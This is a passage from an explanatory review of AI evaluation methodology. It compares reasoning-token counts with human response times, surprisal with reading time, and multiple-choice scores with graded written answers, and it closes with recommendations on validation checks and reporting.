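Hu and Wang compared easier and harder arithmetic problems in four ways, such as one digit against two, or no carrying against carrying. Across two models, two formats and three effort settings, the models reasoned at greater length on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The carrying effect was also weaker when the problems were in words, as it was for people. Simply writing more for problems that look long would not easily produce this.

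Hu and Wang's other main finding is that the correlations with people's times were nearly identical at low, medium and high effort. They take this as a sign that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems. This finding is less informative because the effort setting changed the token counts so little that the correlations would be expected to change little too. In arithmetic the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and elsewhere its effect was small compared with the differences between tasks.

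An earlier experiment that Hu and Wang summarise gives better evidence on habits. In it, models learned to reason by imitating the text of a stronger model. The average correlation with human time was 0.64 for the original models and 0.34 for the imitators, so copying long solutions can produce part of the correlation, but probably not all of it. The original models had also learned by reinforcement, which rewards correct answers, and this may have taught them to use tokens where they help.

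The link may not extend to unfamiliar material. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gave people and reasoning models tasks with made-up words and found no general relation between people's response times and the number of reasoning tokens, although the relation was positive for OpenAI's o4-mini. The test was not sensitive. It had 50 items, so only correlations above about 0.28 would be statistically significant, and it averaged three runs per item, fewer than were needed for any of the three models in Arthur's study.

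### Long attempts that fail

Even where models and people agree about which items are hard, they differ in how the length of an attempt relates to success. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same item. On H-ARC, people's successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, and the reverse was true for models. The pattern was the same on intuitive reasoning problems, where models' reasoning was about 28% shorter in correct responses than in incorrect ones. People's correct responses took about 11% longer than their incorrect ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

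Failed reasoning on H-ARC contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang accounted for its length. On a third task, relational reasoning, failed reasoning contained more repetition. This task fits the pattern less well, because successful attempts were longer than failed ones when Wang analysed the models separately. However, each model made only five to eight errors.

Wang had only one attempt by each model at each item, so the comparison is between models that solved an item and models that didn't. It can't show whether one model's longer attempts at the same item are more likely to fail than its shorter ones. *How AI agents search* also found that correct answers usually came from shorter search records, though the effects were small and there were some exceptions.

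An unusually quick answer from a person may be a guess, but with a model the warning sign is unusually long reasoning, which may mean that the answer is wrong.

### Surprisal and reading time

The number of reasoning tokens measures effort over a whole problem. Within a sentence, a standard model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for an expected word as for an unexpected one, so counting operations can't identify the hard words. Surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word, varies from word to word, and psychologists use it to predict how long people take to read each word.

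After "cream and", the word "sugar" has low surprisal, and most people read it quickly. Researchers typically estimate how much reading time each unit of surprisal adds, while accounting for word length and frequency. Suppose each bit adds 4 milliseconds. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits, so the second should take 36 milliseconds longer to read.

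Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) review a large body of evidence that people read less predictable words more slowly in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*. They also report that surprisal tends to underestimate how much people slow down in complex sentences. In the classic example "The horse raced past the barn fell", many readers have to go back and work out that "raced" means "that someone raced". A word's probability may reflect how unexpected "fell" is, but not the effort of rereading.

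Davidson cites evidence that earlier language models predicted reading time better as they got better at predicting text, but that this did not hold for larger models trained on more text. Trott and colleagues describe the question as still in dispute. A likely reason for the difference is that the largest models were trained on far more text than any person reads. Such a model may easily predict the name of a minor historical figure from the context, while most readers have never seen the name and slow down. The model's surprisal is then too low to account for the slowdown.

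A researcher who wants to predict reading times should choose the model that fits those times best, even if another model has better benchmark scores. A poor fit to reading times is not evidence that a model is bad at language.

### Uses of time and computation

#### Detecting low effort

The best-established use of response times in people is detecting low effort. Reading a question takes a minimum amount of time, so a faster answer suggests that the person didn't read it properly. This check doesn't work for a model, because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a quick answer can't mean that it skipped the question.

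The number of reasoning tokens can indicate that a model answered with little reasoning. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 sent some requests to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. If a third of the responses in a test used no reasoning tokens, the score might reflect the fast model more than the reasoning one. The evaluator could rerun those items at a higher effort setting to see whether the answers improve.

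#### Comparing items

Average reasoning length can help sort items by difficulty before any person has tried them, provided the evaluator runs the model often enough. Suppose the logarithm of a model's token count for one item has a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. By the formula given earlier for comparing two averages, the evaluator needs about 39 runs of each item to detect that one typically takes 20% more tokens than the other, but only three runs of each to detect that one takes twice as many.

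Long reasoning can also mark cases that need a second opinion. In Davidson's experiment, models made the same choice as the human participant on 75% to 95% of the pairs they reasoned about least, and on 51% to 63% of the pairs they reasoned about most. Choosing between the two posts at random would give 50% agreement. The pairs had no correct answer and only one person judged each, so the low agreement doesn't mean that the models chose badly.

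#### Measuring efficiency at fixed accuracy

Token counts are most directly useful for measuring what an answer costs. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning typically accounted for 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens, so a comparison that counts only the visible answer misses nearly all of that spending. It also found that higher effort settings often raised cost much more than accuracy.

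A fair comparison holds accuracy constant, because almost any model can look efficient at a lower accuracy. DeepSeek's model reached 67.1% at low effort and 76.3% at high effort, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of tokens between those two settings, the model needs about 1.6 times its low-effort tokens to reach 72%. The evaluator can then compare that number of tokens with the number another model needs to reach 72% on the same questions, after converting tokens into operations or money if the models differ in size.

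*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) made such a comparison on MiniF2F, a set of mathematical statements whose proofs software can check. With its full reasoning and one attempt per statement, a model proved 34.8% of them, using about 744,000 tokens in total. Without the long reasoning but with several attempts per statement, it proved 36.4%, using about 190,000 tokens. The waiting time fell even more, by a factor of 6.5, because the attempts could run in parallel. As with any pass@k score, the saving depends on being able to identify the successful attempt.

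## Choosing a response type and checking the choice

Multiple-choice answers, written answers, token probabilities and computation each suit some claims better than others, so an evaluator can mostly decide which to record before running a test. Liu and colleagues recommend that designers start with the intended use: what they are testing, who will use the results and how those people should interpret them. The papers on the three benchmarks they studied were vague about this, and HELM's designers left the interpretation to users. Without a stated use, designers tend to choose whatever response type is convenient or common.

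### The steps in order

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a model can answer school science questions that students type in.

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "The model gives correct short answers to school science questions" could be false. "The model understands science" is too vague to test.
2. List what else could produce the response. A right letter could come from a guess or a cue in the options, and a wrong written answer from a strict grader or a token limit.
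3. Pick the response closest to the behaviour in the claim. Students will read text, so the designer should score text.
4. Try a second response type on the same items, such as multiple choice with the same stems. Some items won't convert. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) could reformat 68% of a collection of more than 38,000 exam questions.
5. Grade a sample by the best available standard. Here, two science teachers could mark the written answers without knowing which letters the model chose.
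6. Compare the two responses item by item.
7. Compare rankings, if anyone will use the scores to rank models.
8. Report the choice, the reasons for it and the results of the checks. This covers the description, justification and support that Liu and colleagues ask for.

The item comparison comes before the rankings because similar totals can hide many disagreements between formats. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases in both multiple-choice and free-response form, keeping the patient, image and clinical question the same. The models passed 8 of 42 attempts in multiple choice and 12 of 42 in free response, but 16 of the 42 verdicts changed between formats. Ten passed only in free response and six only in multiple choice. One case about a patient's neck accounted for six of the ten, so which format had more passes depends heavily on which cases the designers included.

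| Claim | Response to record | Main threat | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can pick the right answer from a list | Option letter | Cues in the options or their order | Hide the questions, then reorder the options |
| It can give a fact when asked | Short written answer, matched to a reference | The grader rejects good answers | Read 50 answers marked wrong |
| It can explain or advise | Long written answer, graded with a rubric | The rubric misses a serious error | Get an expert's overall verdict on a sample |
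| It tends to write the grammatical form | Probabilities of minimal pairs | The sentences differ in more than grammar | Read the pairs and report the size of each difference |
| One small model has learned more than another | Bits per byte of the right answer | The order changes in larger models | Compare with models already trained at both sizes |
| The model is right every time | Many written answers per question | Rare failures don't show up | Calculate what failure rate the sample can rule out |
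| A person knows the fact fluently | Response time and correctness | Rapid guessing | Check the accuracy of the fastest answers |
| People make better decisions with the model | What they do afterwards | They ignore or misread good answers | Watch a few real users |

### A validation study with 200 questions

In this invented example, the designer runs one model on 200 science questions, once with four answer options and once without, and the teachers grade the written answers.

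| | Written answer right | Written answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter right | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Letter wrong | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The model scores 70% on multiple choice and 50% in writing. The two formats agree on 140 of the 200 questions, so raw agreement is 70%. Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.375. The difference in scores accounts for 40 of the 60 disagreements and limits pi to at most 0.58.

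The designer can claim that multiple choice overstates what this model writes correctly on these questions by about 20 percentage points. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of questions right in only one format and *n* is the total, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* = 50 and *c* = 10, this is 3.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 27 points.

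The table can also help interpret a larger test. The written answer was right 64% of the time (90/140) when the letter was right, and 17% of the time (10/60) when the letter was wrong. Suppose the 200 questions are a random sample from a bank of 5,000, and the model chooses the right letter on 72% of the bank. The designer can then estimate that the model would write correct answers to about 51% of the bank (0.72 × 0.64 + 0.28 × 0.17), without having teachers grade the other 4,800.

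The designer can't claim that the model knows 70% of the material, but they also can't dismiss the 50 answers that were right only on multiple choice as guesses. Blind guessing on the 100 questions that the model got wrong in writing would produce only about 25 right letters. The rest could come from recognition, elimination, cues in the options or teachers who marked the written answers too strictly. The ten answers that were right only in writing may be ordinary variation between attempts. Having the model write all its answers again would show how often they change.

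Researchers also can't use the 20-point gap to correct other models' scores. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical questions with and without options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, but the drop for individual models ranged from about 24 to 40 points. The study kept every question, so some of the drop probably comes from questions that are unclear without options. Grading errors are unlikely to explain much of it, because an independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 sampled verdicts by the model judge.

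The gap also depends on the questions. In *Green Shielding* (2026), hiding the options lowered accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, but by only 3.9% on MedXpertQA, another medical benchmark. A designer who tests only one model can't tell whether the two formats would rank models in the same order.

### Changing the format while keeping the content

Adding a second response type is more informative when the rest of the evaluation stays the same. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health assistant, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The assistant had to choose a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) and couldn't ask questions.

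In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the study's 60 reference cases to six frontier models. They varied the wording and the answer format separately. A physician checked that the patient-style versions kept the same facts and urgency.

| Wording | Answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
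|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, but the share of emergencies rated too low tripled. With patient-style wording, two model judges gave a C, meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, to every free-text emergency response they rated too low. These responses usually told the patient to seek care the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a test result was high or symptoms returned. The judges had to reduce this conditional advice to one letter.

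Free-text results aren't always worse. In an earlier experiment on a single asthma case, three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in at most 6 of 25 letter answers. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

The emergency figures rest on only four cases. Each format also produced new responses, so the study can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. In smaller models, the format seems to matter mainly when the model selects its answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on three open models' internal representations of the same cases. The classifiers separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly under both formats, but did less well just before the model chose a letter. The researchers don't rule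 out other differences in how the models processed the cases.

### Removing information the item should need

An item has a shortcut if a test-taker can answer it correctly without the information it is meant to require. The options-only tests described earlier check for shortcuts by hiding the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked models to reconstruct the hidden question from its options. The two best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time, which could mean they had seen the questions in training.

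Models also scored higher on questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with options and 14.5 without. But a model with good medical knowledge can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, and easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Each model answered 56% to 71% of the questions correctly but couldn't reconstruct them. Memory of whole questions therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the scores, although a model may have seen a question it can't reconstruct.

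The reverse check removes a suspected cue and changes nothing else. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was reading faces to know when to stop tapping. Hans had passed earlier tests without his trainer present because other questioners gave the same cue.

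### Comparing scores with other tests and the real task

A score should correlate with other measures of the same capability (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of different ones (discriminant validity). Evaluators can check both by testing several capabilities in several formats and comparing the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose that, across a group of models, multiple-choice chemistry scores correlate at 0.80 with written chemistry scores and at 0.90 with multiple-choice history scores. The shared format or some general ability would then seem to affect the scores more than chemistry ability does.

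Scores often correlate highly across language models because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis of a public leaderboard in which one factor explained 72% of the benchmarks' shared variation and correlated with parameter count. A correlation among models of similar strength is therefore better evidence that two formats measure the same thing.

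The most direct way to check the choice is to test whether the score predicts performance on the real task. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of language models that assisted health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their tests and diagnoses after using the models, and they preferred the notes written with a model's help. But they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. An evaluator who recorded only the workers' opinions would have concluded that the assistant was a success.

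Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of assumption that can make a benchmark score misleading about real use. Task assumptions are about the conversation, such as whether patients describe their symptoms as clearly as the test questions do. A better benchmark can address these. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, such as whether a favourable opinion leads to a better decision, and testing them requires data on people's decisions or health.

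### When two responses disagree

The gap between the two scores in the science study shows that the original claim covered two abilities, because the model recognises more correct answers than it can write. Only the written score, 50%, is direct evidence of whether the model can answer students' questions. The average of the two scores, 60%, doesn't estimate anything a student would see.

Before drawing that conclusion, the designer should read the answers to the 60 questions on which the formats disagree. Suppose that, of the 50 questions answered correctly only in multiple choice, eight had written answers that the teachers wrongly rejected and another 12 were unclear without their options. Correcting the eight and dropping the 12 from both formats leaves 188 questions, with scores of 68% on multiple choice and 57% on written answers, and reduces the gap from 20 points to 11.

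The designer also has to read a sample of the answers where the formats agree, because those may contain the same kinds of error. Correcting only the disagreements would make the formats look more alike than they are.

### Modelling several responses together

A statistical model can combine different kinds of response without simply averaging their scores. In the earlier example about the main gas in air, half the test-takers knew the answer. Those who knew it chose the right letter 95% of the time and wrote the right answer 80% of the time. Those who didn't know it did so 25% and 2% of the time. If someone chooses the right letter but writes a wrong answer, the odds that they know the fact are

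(0.95/0.25) × (0.20/0.98) = 0.78

That is a 44% chance of knowing it. If both answers are right, the chance is 99%.

This calculation assumes that one kind of knowledge underlies both responses. It also assumes that errors in the two formats are independent, both among people who have that knowledge and among people who lack it. The second assumption fails if, for example, a test-taker misreads the question both times. The second wrong answer then adds little evidence, but the calculation gives it full weight.

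The first assumption can be tested. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares two item-response models for each pair of benchmarks in a set of 56. The first model gives each language model one ability for both benchmarks, and the second gives it a separate ability for each. The comparison favors whichever better predicts the language models' response patterns. A designer could run the same comparison on multiple-choice letters and written answers. If separate abilities predict better, combining the two response types into one score loses information.

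More detailed statistical models depend more on the researcher's choices. Jo and Wilson fitted two models of underlying skills to the same answers from seven language models. One included a skill for world knowledge, which could account for some of the poor results on a film-recommendation task. In the other, those results counted as weak social reasoning, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly lower. Readers therefore need the separate scores alongside any combined estimate.

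### Three cases

#### Comparing small models during training

When a developer trains small models to choose between datasets, bits per byte is usually a better response to record than written answers. The main risk is that the datasets will rank differently with full-size models.

The developer can check this against past results. Four datasets already used at both sizes give six pairs to compare. The small models' bits per byte might predict, in five of the six, which full-size model writes more correct solutions, but a random order would do at least as well 17% of the time, so the developer needs more than four datasets.

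Jo and Wilson accept that benchmarks can serve as engineering tools if they are quick and track what developers care about. But they point out that even a rough tool depends on assumptions, which matter more when people reuse the score elsewhere. A low bits-per-byte score may be enough to choose a dataset, but it doesn't show that the resulting model can solve problems.

#### Testing medical advice from a deployed assistant

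"The assistant gives correct medical advice" is a claim about conversations, so an exam score is only an initial check. Multiple-choice scores can also understate the differences between models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, each provider's larger model outscored its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points when answer options were shown and 13.4 points when they weren't.

The next stage is expert grading of full answers. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases. Physicians rated each response in 11 areas, including accuracy, safety and suitability for the local setting, without knowing who had written it.

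A test that records only a single response still leaves out the patient's reply. In the triage study, 37% of free-text responses asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that the model can ask questions before the test scores its advice.

Testing with real users comes last. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two versions of an assistant with a minimally prompted chatbot. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 US adults. Clinicians rated the assistants' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about equally safe, and a larger share of the people who used the assistants felt prepared for their visit. These results support claims about the conversations and how people felt after them, but a claim about better care would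 need data from the visits.

#### Comparing people with models on a reasoning test

ConceptARC is a simpler version of the coloured-grid puzzles in H-ARC. Mitchell's group asked people and three reasoning models, including o3, to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. When the grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples without using the intended concept.

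If people and models both got 80% of the grids right, grid accuracy alone would show no difference between them. But people would have given both the right grid and the intended rule on 72% of the puzzles, compared with 56% for models. Requiring both comes closer to measuring whether they grasped the concept, while grid accuracy measures whether they solved the puzzles.

Like other written reasoning, the stated rule may not match how the solver solved the puzzle. The models, unlike the people, also read the grids as arrays of numbers. A designer could give some people the number version to see how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format. Times and token counts shouldn't be combined into one score, but the designer could check whether people and models spend longest on the same puzzles.

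### The evaluation card and what to report

Jo and Wilson propose an evaluation card that records four decisions behind a score. A card for the science study might read:

- Meaning of capability: a higher score means that the model writes more correct answers to questions like these.
- Task structure: all questions count equally, although some test recall and others require a calculation.
- Sources of systematic variation: the prompt and decoding settings were fixed, and each question had only one wording, so the score may not hold for other phrasings.
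- Robustness checks: an item-response model gave the same conclusions as the average score, or the card explains why it didn't.

Jo and Wilson's robustness check asks whether the conclusions hold under a different theory of capability. The card doesn't specifically ask for a second response type or expert grades, so the evaluator should report those too. At a minimum, readers need the model, prompt and decoding details listed earlier, along with:

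- the claim and the intended use
- the response recorded, and how software or graders turned it into a score
- the options and their order, if the test showed any
- the number of missing or unreadable responses, and how the evaluator scored them
- the chance level, and the score without the question if the test showed options
- who graded the sample, how many responses they graded, and how well they agreed
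- the score on a second response type, with all four counts from the item-by-item comparison
- how many questions the evaluator dropped, and why
- the uncertainty from the choice of questions
- any result on the real task, or a statement that nobody has tested it
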